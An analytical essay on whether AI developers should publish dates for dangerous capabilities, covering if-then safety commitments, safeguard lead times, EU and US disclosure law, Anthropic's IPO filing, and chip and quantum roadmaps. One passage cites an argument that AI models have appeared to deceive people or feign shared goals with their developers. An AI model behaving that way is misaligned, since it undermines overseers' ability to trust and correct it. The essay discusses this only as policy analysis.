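The buffer between the alert threshold and the main one is measured in capability, but the people who build safeguards need to know how many months it gives them. Suppose models would take 12 months to cross it at the old pace of progress. At twice that pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, they would cross it in six months.

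Google DeepMind allows for this problem. Its staff may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer. But to know whether the buffer is large enough, they have to estimate how quickly models are improving and how long the safeguards will take.

Tests may also stop giving useful warnings as models improve. Painter describes a set of AI research tasks that METR designed to take human experts eight hours. By early 2025, language models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Once models pass the hardest available tests, evaluators can no longer use failures to show that a capability is still out of reach. Painter suggests that some triggers could depend on other evidence, such as incident reports or how people actually use the models. Google DeepMind already lets its staff consider how much AI speeds up the company's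 own research.

### When the warning comes too late

The main objection to if-then commitments is that safeguards take time to put in place. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the tests give only six months' warning, it will be a year late even if everyone follows the policy.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a more general form of this argument. At each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make the next stage safe. AI systems may do most of that work, but they will need time too.

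Karnofsky largely accepts the problem. He warns that dangerous capabilities could emerge quickly while "key risk mitigations take a long time to develop". If this happens within a few years, he says, if-then commitments may not be ready to contain the risk. In 2024, nobody could guarantee when developers would be able to make models reliably refuse harmful requests.

Google DeepMind may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always predict what a more advanced model will need. Waiting is reasonable for a filter that engineers can retrain in a few weeks, but much less so for security that needs new hardware or buildings. The company reduces the risk of waiting by recommending security levels in advance and, where it thinks appropriate, applying some safeguards before the threshold.

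OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a company can add some safeguards quickly, but with high computing overhead. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring that added about 20 percent in computing overhead. A company that can absorb that overhead may be able to react late, but it can't build a new security culture or train a workforce as quickly.

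The lead-time objection is also much weaker against a developer that really will wait until the safeguard is ready before training or releasing the dangerous model. A short warning then costs the developer money but doesn't make the public less safe.

Whether developers will stop is uncertain. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training at a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to follow the recommendations only when it is confident the other relevant developers are too.

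GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for Anthropic to admit such constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. That may be right, but the company has still given up a promise that would have protected the public if its safeguards were late.

Developers have sometimes stopped or slowed down voluntarily. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks, though it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. A six-week delay wouldn't help much with a safeguard that takes 18 months.

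Painter describes a harder case, in which a competitor already has a dangerous model and one developer's pause might not reduce the risk. Early proposals for these policies included an escape clause that let the developer continue if it told the authorities that the risk was already intolerably high and called for the state to intervene. A government or a school can't rely on one developer's promise to wait, because another developer may create the capability first.

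AI might also shorten lead times. If it doubled the speed of all the work on an 18-month safeguard, the developer could finish in nine months. But AI will probably speed up construction, parliamentary votes and staff training less than software development, so these slower steps could take up most of the remaining lead time.

### When would a date change the decision?

In a hypothetical case, an agency needs 18 months to build a safeguard, and it can start now or wait six months for its next budget. Starting now costs one extra unit of money, but it prevents four units of damage if the safeguard is needed between 18 and 24 months from now.

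| When the capability arrives | If the agency starts now | If it waits six months | Damage avoided by starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before month 18 | Not ready | Not ready | 0 |
| Between months 18 and 24 | Ready | Not ready | 4 |
| After month 24 | Ready | Ready | 0 |

Starting now is worthwhile if 4 × *p* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that the capability arrives between months 18 and 24. So the agency should start now if *p* is above 25 percent.

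Suppose a developer privately estimates a 10 percent chance of arrival before month 18, a 40 percent chance between months 18 and 24, and a 50 percent chance after that. With those estimates, starting now has an expected benefit of 1.6 and a cost of 1, so the developer would start. An official who has to guess might put the chance of arrival between months 18 and 24 at only 15 percent. She would expect a benefit of 0.6, so she would wait.

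Now suppose the developer tells her only that the capability is "about two years" away. This is an honest summary, because the developer thinks there is an even chance that it will arrive by month 24. But the official sees that she can wait for the next budget and still be ready in month 24, so she waits, which is the wrong decision given the developer's own probabilities.

The same date could also summarize a very different forecast. If the developer saw a 40 percent chance of arrival before month 18, 10 percent between months 18 and 24, and 50 percent later, its median would still be two years. Starting now would have an expected benefit of only 0.4, so waiting would be better. The official should also look for a cruder safeguard that she could finish within a few months, because there is a 40 percent chance that the better one would be too late even if she started now.

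The probabilities would help the official choose correctly in both cases, while the single date could mislead her. But she also has to trust the numbers. If she thought the developer was exaggerating to attract investors, she might cut its 40 percent estimate to 20 percent and wait after all.

The forecast matters less when the potential damage is very large. If starting now could save 20 units rather than four, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 5 percent, so even the official who guessed 15 percent would start. The forecast also matters less for safeguards that work against several threats. Karnofsky gives strong security for model weights as an example, because it would probably help even against risks that nobody has thought of yet.

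A good plan also allows for the forecast being wrong. thezvi argues that people should prepare for superintelligence in 2027 but have a fallback in case it takes longer. Security planners face a similar problem with quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption at an unknown date.

### A government writing a law

Governments may need several years to prepare. In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a possible timetable for turning if-then commitments into regulation. Companies and other institutions would try voluntary commitments for a year or two, and formal standards and outside audits would begin to follow. Policymakers could start writing regulations based on proven practices after "two or so years" at the earliest, or around September 2026. The timetable doesn't include the time needed to pass the regulations or set up an agency to enforce them.

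Governments can act before standards are mature. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that releasing early versions and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough. According to GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have already based laws on developers' safety frameworks. This saved time but risked copying rules that still had serious gaps.

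Dates would help a legislature mainly when it is choosing between an imperfect law now and a better one later. If developers saw a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027, waiting two years for better standards would look reckless. If they saw a 5 percent chance, waiting might be reasonable. The exact month wouldn't matter much. Once lawmakers pass a law that applies whenever a model reaches a certain capability, it can work without a forecast.

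Policymakers lack good information even about the present. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that they find it hard to get "a strong sense" of how fast AI is progressing, because most research happens inside the leading companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the policymaking process "was built for a slower world". The company's proposals include independent evaluation and government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

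OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common standards based on capability thresholds. As InfoCom describes the proposal, each time a company's models were about to cross a threshold, the company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the standards or what governments would do. If a government wanted to judge the evidence itself, it would have to hire experts before any company reached the first threshold, so it would need a rough idea of when that might be.

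Some campaigners think if-then commitments have themselves delayed government action. They argue that advocates should have put more effort into measures such as legal liability and licensing, which governments can introduce without waiting for a capability test. Supporters answer that testing and safeguards have changed how companies behave, while attempts to slow AI down directly have achieved little.

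### A security team protecting model weights

Many developers base their security plans on levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. Painter explains that Level 3 should deter hackers who don't work for a state, while the levels above it begin to address attacks by states. Experts disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state, and for how long.

Anthropic recommends security roughly at Level 4 once AI systems can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate research in fields such as weapons and AI. It doesn't promise to reach that level whatever its competitors do. Its security deadlines, one of which has already slipped by several months, show that such work takes time.

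Smaller developers may have even more trouble. Painter had heard that a company with 30 employees might have to stop its research and put everyone on security to meet a higher standard. He thinks security could one day become "the rate-limiting step" in developing more advanced models.

A large developer's security team gains little from a public date because it can ask colleagues for a private forecast. Public forecasts would be more useful to equipment suppliers, small developers and the government agencies that help companies defend themselves. These groups mainly need to know when a model will become valuable enough that a state would try to steal it, which could be well before anyone calls it AGI.

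### An agency training workers

An employment agency has to plan around the length of its courses. If a two-year course starts in January 2027, its students will look for work at the beginning of 2029. The agency also needs time to design the course and hire teachers before it starts.

General capability levels are very little help to such an agency, with or without dates. An AI agent might be good at booking travel but bad at running a payroll, and employers may take years to adopt a system that already works. A course planner needs forecasts of technical ability, prices and adoption for particular occupations.

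A single date for AGI could do harm. A student who gave up a bookkeeping course because a developer expected AGI in 2028 could lose several years of higher pay if it arrived in 2035. Retraining is also a riskier investment than computer security, because skills learned for the wrong trade may not be much use in another.

Karnofsky thinks that if-then commitments don't suit risks that build up through many small incidents, and that noticing problems and reacting may work better for such risks. Job losses may follow this pattern. An agency could watch vacancies and wages in each occupation, and offer shorter courses to react faster. A six-month course requires a much less ambitious forecast than a two-year one.

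### Can anyone hold a developer to an undated claim?

A developer that says only that its AI will eventually do the work of an organization can answer any doubt by saying that the time hasn't come yet. It can also change its private forecast from 2026 to 2029 without explaining what went wrong.

Outsiders can still check an undated claim if it is precisely defined and they have enough access. Anthropic illustrates its "dramatic acceleration" threshold with numbers. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that rate would bring an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate would mean achieving an 81-fold gain in one year.

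METR's reviews show that outsiders can check undated claims rigorously. In its May review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It recommended that Anthropic publish other evidence that could show progress earlier. OpenAI's research intern milestone, by contrast, had a date but no required success rate, so outsiders had less to test. A precise definition and outside access can therefore matter more than a date.

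Outside access is still limited. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes several of the April changes but finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability. OpenAI wants to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity scores for text prediction. According to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

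When access comes with conditions, evaluators can at least tell readers what is missing. METR's November report on Anthropic included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see which parts of the argument they had to take on trust.

Painter worries that companies could publish detailed test results that no independent expert examines closely. He also wants companies to test each model on harder and harder tasks until it fails some. If a model passes every test, the results show what it can do but not where its abilities end.

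Even good testing can only establish whether a model has reached a capability level. If an evaluator finds that a model crossed a threshold in August, outsiders can't tell from that result whether the developer had expected this and prepared for it or was taken by surprise. To judge that, they would need to know what the developer had forecast.

Testing can't make a company respond, either. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise from 2020 to pause AI development if systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' goals. It argues that AI models have since done such things or come close, and that companies should pause now. The argument chooses its conditions with hindsight, and "what looks like deceptive behaviour" could include a trivial test result. But it identifies a real danger. Capabilities often improve gradually, so without a fixed date for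 a decision, people can get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

Deadlines for safety work solve part of this problem. Anthropic describes the items on its roadmap as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments. But outsiders can't tell whether a deadline is early enough unless they also have some idea of when the dangerous capability will arrive.

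## What does the law require, and what does it discourage?

Some laws affect what developers say about the timing of AI capabilities, though none sets a timetable for the capabilities themselves. In the European Union, regulators ask certain developers to estimate when their models will become more dangerous. American securities law doesn't call for such estimates, and investors can sue a company over a poorly supported date in the documents it uses to sell them shares.

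### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks from general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly those powerful enough to do serious harm across the EU. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) offers one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to these models, and companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework.

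In the framework, a company divides risks into tiers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the tiers must be measurable and that at least one must be higher than any the company has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company then estimates, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

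Suppose a company's best model has reached the second of four tiers for cyber attacks. The company has to estimate when it will have a model in the third. It doesn't have to give a date for the fourth tier, predict what its competitors will do, or say when it expects AGI. On a plain reading of the law, a model counts as soon as the company has it, even if nobody outside the company can use it.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company may consider surveys and aggregate forecasts, including ones it produces with other providers. It must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For instance, it could estimate a 30 percent chance of reaching the third tier by mid-2027 and a 70 percent chance by the end of 2028, and explain that both figures assume its computing power will grow as planned.

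But Measure 1.1 sets no minimum precision, so "between 2027 and 2040" would count as a range of dates. That range would hardly help an official who has to decide this year whether to pay for a safeguard. The justification may then be more useful than the estimate, because the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could ask which assumption makes the range so wide.

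Other parts of the chapter also require companies to look ahead. Signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from current research and adoption when identifying risks. Samwald and colleagues suggest forecasting general trends, such as those in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use. A company that follows this advice will already have much of what it needs for a timeline estimate.

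### Who sees the estimate

A company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. EU law protects the confidentiality of this information. Samwald and colleagues add that the AI Office will treat what companies submit about future developments as subject to change.

These terms address two likely reasons developers leave dates out. Competitors don't see the estimate, so they can't learn from it, and journalists can't quote it against the company if it turns out to be wrong. The drawback is that the public doesn't see it either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies publish high-level summaries of their frameworks when needed to reduce risks. A summary could leave the estimate out, so an undated public framework doesn't show that the company has made no forecast.

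Anthropic does say something similar in its public roadmap, where it calls automated R&D "plausible, as soon as early 2027". A regulator working from Measure 1.1 would also want to know why Anthropic chose that year and what could make the estimate wrong.

Estimates can quickly go out of date. A company has to review its framework within 12 months of putting a model on the market and at least once a year after that, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. In each review, it considers how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It also keeps a log of what it changed and why. After a few years, the AI Office could use these records to see how a company's forecasts had changed, which outsiders can rarely do.

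An annual review may still be too slow. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by years within twelve months, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. If a company's estimate moved that far, officials would need to know before the next annual review. The early-review rule might cover such a change, but mainly if the company recognised that it made its safeguards inadequate.

### What it means to sign

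By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Some did not sign every chapter, and some may not have models that pose systemic risk. When companies first signed in the summer of 2025, xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The code isn't legally binding, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but it may show in another way that it has done so. The request for a timeline estimate is in the code, not the act, so a company that doesn't sign could perhaps comply without one.

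Signing the code doesn't prove compliance either. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. A signatory that left out its estimates would find it harder to argue that it had followed the code, but the Commission might not pursue a company over a missing or vague forecast. It would probably care more about a missing safeguard.

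### Combining the companies' forecasts

The AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce in February 2026 to help companies apply the code consistently. At the taskforce's meeting on 27 March, participants discussed having the companies make forecasts twice a year, which would then be combined and anonymised. The signatories had questions about the idea.

Combining companies' forecasts fits Measure 1.1, which already lets companies use joint forecasts. It could also give the AI Office more current information than an annual review, and let a company give an honest estimate without being publicly linked to it. However, the combined number could easily measure the wrong thing.

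If three companies estimate their chances of crossing a dangerous tier within a year at 60, 15 and 15 percent, the average is 30 percent. But an official preparing for the danger needs to know the chance that at least one company will cross. That chance is 71 percent if the three are independent, and between 60 and 71 percent if progress at one tends to go with progress at the others. The median, 15 percent, would be even less informative than the average because it would not reflect the 60 percent estimate at all.

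The companies would also have to forecast the same event. Under the code each company defines its own tiers, so "the next tier" could be a modest step for one and a very dangerous capability for another. The taskforce would need to agree on a common milestone before combining their forecasts.

Anonymity is harder to maintain when few companies take part. In the example, a company that had answered 15 percent could work out from the published average that the other two answers added up to 75, and so that at least one rival thought itself much closer to the milestone. A sudden jump in the combined figure could also lead rivals to suspect a discovery. The AI Office could reduce this problem by keeping the results to itself, but then governments outside the EU and the public couldn't use them.

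Another risk is that companies would copy the combined forecast into their own frameworks, because it would be easy to justify and nobody could single them out for being wrong. The AI Office would then lose what a company knew about its own unreleased models, which is the main reason to ask a developer rather than an outside forecaster.

At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about how people use models and how the models behave could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This could improve the forecasts indirectly, since companies that follow the code should use such monitoring to inform their timeline estimates. The summary at the top of CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*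 covers model safety, systemic risk and copyright, and mentions no decision on combined forecasts.

### Why a date in a prospectus is risky

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. The main part is the prospectus, which tells investors about the company's business and its risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They generally don't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

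In 1995 Congress added Section 27A to the act, creating a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for future products. A company has a defence against private lawsuits if it identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. But the safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public.

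A company can legally include a forecast in an IPO prospectus, and the forecast isn't untrue merely because it fails. Judges have long dismissed some claims over forecasts that came with specific warnings, and a company that honestly held a reasonable opinion has a good argument. The legal risk is greatest when the company knew something that investors didn't.

Suppose a company's prospectus gave December 2027 as the date for an automated researcher, but the company internally estimated a 20 percent chance of meeting it. Investors could argue that the date misled them, even if the company was aiming for it. They would have a weaker case if the prospectus had included the 20 percent estimate. Securities law therefore makes giving a date alone riskier than giving a date with a probability, but a cautious lawyer might well recommend giving neither.

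The possible damages are large. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). If the price fell to $73 and the buyers of all those shares won a claim, the damages would be about $9.8 billion, minus any losses Anthropic could show had other causes. Separating the causes would be difficult because the price can fall without a missed milestone, as it did on the first day of trading, from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close.

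Saying nothing has legal risks too. Companies must tell investors about known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to significantly affect their business. They can also face legal trouble for describing something as a mere possibility after it has happened. The State of AI, a commentary on Anthropic's offering, describes a similar dilemma over the danger of AI. If Anthropic described the danger as its own staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers could use the filing against it. If it played the danger down, the filing would contradict public statements by one of its senior safety researchers. The commentary adds that securities law assumes the worst outcome for investors is losing money.

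The IPO exclusion won't explain for long why Anthropic gives no dates for its capability levels. Now that the company is public, it can use the statutory safe harbor for forecasts in its ordinary reports and announcements, provided the forecasts meet the conditions. If it still gives no dates in 2027, it probably has other reasons.

OpenAI may face the same choice later. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, though Sam Altman has signalled that it wouldn't go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If OpenAI did go public, its lawyers would have to decide what to tell investors about its target of having an automated researcher by March 2028.

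### What Anthropic told investors about timing

Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. The company warned in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This second warning concerns lead time but gives investors no estimate of when the problem might occur.

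The company was much more exact about money. By its 10 November version, it had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, and that much of the rest extends through 2045. An investor can see how much Anthropic owes in a given period, but not what it expects Claude to be able to do by then.

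This matters because Anthropic's plans depend on future capabilities. After a close reading of the October filing, thezvi concluded that the core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals without it. A 2030 revenue forecast that ignored when or whether this happened would omit much of the plan.

The most revealing statements about timing concern the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Zinner (2026) compared the three public versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found that Anthropic changed these statements twice in about two weeks.

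In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, wording that Cotra also quotes. On 10 November it replaced this wording with a determination that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo, reports the same change between the two November versions.

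The filing used the word "imminently", and the change came eight days later. An investor reading the filing on 2 November couldn't have known whether to expect the change that week or the following spring. Anthropic also didn't have to wait for a new model to make its determination. Under the policy, it can meet the threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress.

The determination is therefore partly a forecast, for which Anthropic gave the public no date. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the determination is about the pace of progress across models.

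Safety policies should take expectations into account for good reason. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for clear evidence from the scores would start its precautions late. But outsiders can't easily examine expectations. In its report on Anthropic, METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

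### Did the law keep dates out of the filing?

The law may have discouraged developers from giving dates, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did. Legal concerns could explain the vague wording and the lack of dates, but so could real uncertainty or a wish to keep information from competitors. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's report, which included the forecasts, were meant to keep information from competitors.

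The changes between versions are equally hard to interpret. During a review, SEC staff may ask a company to justify its claims or say more about its risks, and companies often revise their filings in response. However, National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* cautions that some changes instead reflect new developments or a decision by management. Anthropic may have changed the paragraph about its threshold because a regulator asked a question, its lawyers worried about an outdated warning, or its researchers changed their minds.

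Whatever the reason, the offering brought the threshold to a much larger audience. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, but anyone who read the latest prospectus could see it nine days before trading began.

Dates are more awkward for a listed company that has said it might slow down. In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders acknowledged that safe development might require moderating the pace of progress, according to Playtech. If the company had already given investors a date for automated research, a slowdown could delay the milestone and the revenue investors expected from it. The founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so ordinary shareholders couldn't easily vote to stop a slowdown. They could still sell their shares, or sue if they thought the date had misled them.

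Anthropic could deal with some of this by including the condition in the forecast, for example by saying that automated research is likely by a certain year unless the industry agrees to slow down. Investors would then know that a delay for safety was possible. The company would still have to defend the year it chose.

### California's safety law

As signed in September 2025, California's advanced AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It doesn't require them to forecast when their models will reach those thresholds, so a developer could comply with a framework that gives no such dates.

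The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's most advanced models, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A published forecast that a model wouldn't reach a dangerous capability before 2029 could fall under this rule. If the model reached it in 2027, the developer would want to show what the forecast was based on, and it would have a record of this if it had already written down its assumptions and uncertainties for the AI Office.

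## What happened when other industries dated their roadmaps?

Chipmakers, quantum computing companies and carmakers have published dates for technology that nobody had built. For about two decades, competing chipmakers and their suppliers used shared dates to plan their investments. Carmakers and technology firms missed many of their dates for driverless cars by years. In quantum computing, the most useful dates have been deadlines for protecting data against quantum computers.

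### How chipmakers planned together

A new generation of computer chips needs new printing machines, materials and test equipment, which come from many companies. In the early 1990s, suppliers had trouble working out what American chipmakers would need, according to the analyst Dan Hutcheson in Slashdot's *Transistors Will Stop Shrinking in 2021, Moore's Law Roadmap Predicts*.

In November 1992, about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas to agree on a 15-year plan for making computer chips. *International Technology Roadmaps*, a history by Spencer and Seidel (2004), reproduces the plan's main table. The plan was for feature size, roughly the smallest detail a factory can print on a chip, to fall from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.35 in 1995, 0.25 in 1998, 0.18 in 2001, 0.12 in 2004 and 0.10 in 2007. Each year is when production was planned to start.

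The planners also set a target for processing costs and divided it among the manufacturing steps. They gave 35 percent to lithography, which prints the circuit patterns. For 1998, this was about $1.33 of the $3.80 that chipmakers expected to spend on each square centimetre of silicon. A lithography company could therefore see when customers would want its next machine, how fine a pattern the machine had to print and roughly what customers could afford. Many organizations used the roadmap to plan their development and decide what to invest in first.

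A schedule also helped the companies find weak points. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, explains that they looked for likely "showstoppers", technologies that would delay everything else without more research. Without dates, it would have been hard to tell which technology was late. By the end of the decade, industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined the Americans, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

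### How accurate were the chip dates?

Accuracy varied widely between quantities. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future*, which compares old predictions with the chips of 2016, finds that the planners underestimated how fast chip features would shrink. But they expected larger wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) too soon. A presentation by Allan (2010) projected production on 450 mm wafers for 2014 to 2016. EDACafe (2020) quotes a later roadmap in which these wafers were still only a possibility.

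| Forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size of 0.25 micrometres | 1998 | Factories reached it a year early |
| Wafers of up to 400 mm | From 1998 | Chipmakers were using 300 mm wafers in 2016 |
| Production on 450 mm wafers | 2014 to 2016 | Still only a possible future step in 2020 |
| Maximum clock frequency rising 41 percent a year | 2001 edition | Planners had cut the forecast to 4 percent a year by 2013 |

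The error in clock frequency, the number of steps a chip can perform per second, was large. At 41 percent a year, chips would become about 31 times as fast in a decade, compared with about 1.5 times at 4 percent. By 2013 the industry had repeatedly cut back projections that went more than five years ahead.

The industry partly made its own forecasts come true. In 1992 SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, set out to shorten the gap between chip generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap kept the three-year gap, but after the 0.25-micrometre generation arrived early, the 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year pace. A supplier that kept to the old dates would have risked losing its customers.

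Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* similarly argues that it became a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies worked hard to keep up with it and feared falling behind. But a shared date wasn't enough to get the industry to switch to 450 mm wafers, partly because better lithography could reduce the savings. It's also hard to know how fast the industry would have moved without a roadmap, and Flamm thinks growing global competition contributed to the faster pace.

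Chipmakers found it much harder to slow down together. Flamm reports repeated calls to leave the two-year cycle because it was expensive, but no company could easily do so while its rivals might keep going. A shared timetable probably won't be enough for AI developers who want to pace their progress. They might also need legal protection. Chipmakers could coordinate their timing because a US law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited immunity from antitrust rules.

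### Why the chip roadmap ended

The semiconductor industry published the last international edition of its roadmap in 2016. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) gave the official explanation that research needs and technical challenges had changed. Semiconductor Digest said more bluntly that only a few companies were still developing the most advanced manufacturing methods, and that each had a secret roadmap and little reason to compare it with anyone else's.

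The old trend was also nearing its end. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) summarizes a forecast from the roadmap's final edition that by 2021 shrinking transistors would no longer be economical, although manufacturers could still stack them in layers.

A successor roadmap, also shared, covers whole computer systems and extends 15 years ahead. Its chairman, Gargini, points out in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) that the old roadmap anticipated nanosheet transistors in 2013, about a decade before manufacturers planned to introduce them.

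The comparison with AI is limited because the chip planners dated the properties of a component, not what people would be able to do with it. In 1992 they could forecast features of 0.10 micrometres without foreseeing the smartphone. Forecasting the computing power available for AI in 2030 would be similar, but dating an AI system that can invent things is much closer to predicting the smartphone.

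### IBM's years and Google's milestones

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are easily disturbed, so engineers want to combine many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit. In 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the company's plan to use a thousand physical qubits for each logical one.

IBM and Google both publish roadmaps with technical tests for each step, but IBM's dates for future steps are much more complete. The table lists the machines from IBM (2025) and IBM's roadmap page (as of May 2026), along with the milestones from Google Quantum AI's *Roadmap to a large error-corrected quantum computer*. A gate is one basic operation on qubits.

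| Company | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Kookaburra: one module with quantum memory and logic | 2026 |
| IBM | Cockatoo: two linked modules | 2027 |
| IBM | Nighthawk improved to run 15,000 gates | 2028 |
| IBM | Starling: 200 logical qubits, 100 million gates | 2029 |
| IBM | Blue Jay: 2,000 logical qubits, 1 billion gates | "2033+" |
| Google | Milestone 1: a calculation beyond ordinary computers | Reached in 2019 |
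| Google | Milestone 2: a prototype logical qubit | Reached in 2023 |
| Google | Milestone 3: a long-lived logical qubit, using about 1,000 physical qubits | "2025+" |
| Google | Milestone 4: a module that performs logical operations, about 10,000 physical qubits | None |
| Google | Milestone 5: engineering scale-up, about 100,000 physical qubits | None |
| Google | Milestone 6: an error-corrected computer, about 1 million physical qubits | None |

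Google's plan is partly dated. Google describes the whole roadmap as taking about ten years, and Data Center Dynamics' *Google opens quantum computer data center and R&D lab* reports that the company planned a commercial system by 2029. Outsiders can also judge whether Google has reached the third milestone, a long-lived logical qubit, without a date, because Google Quantum AI defines it as one that lasts for a million computational steps.

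IBM has kept some of its near-term dates. In 2023 it passed 1,000 qubits with its Condor chip, as planned, and it introduced its Heron chip the same year. But it changed its plans for Kookaburra. In an earlier plan, Kookaburra was a system of about 4,000 qubits due in 2025. It is now a single module, due in 2026, that tests whether memory and logic can work together. IBM may have had good technical reasons for the change, but releasing this module would not meet the original goal, even though the name is the same.

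The opposite happened with the goal for 2028. IBM (2024) promised that a system called Flamingo would run 15,000 gates by then. IBM now intends to reach that number with Nighthawk instead. Constellation Research's *IBM launches IBM Quantum Nighthawk processor* reports that this processor has already launched. A customer who had planned around the number of gates could keep that plan even though the machine had changed.

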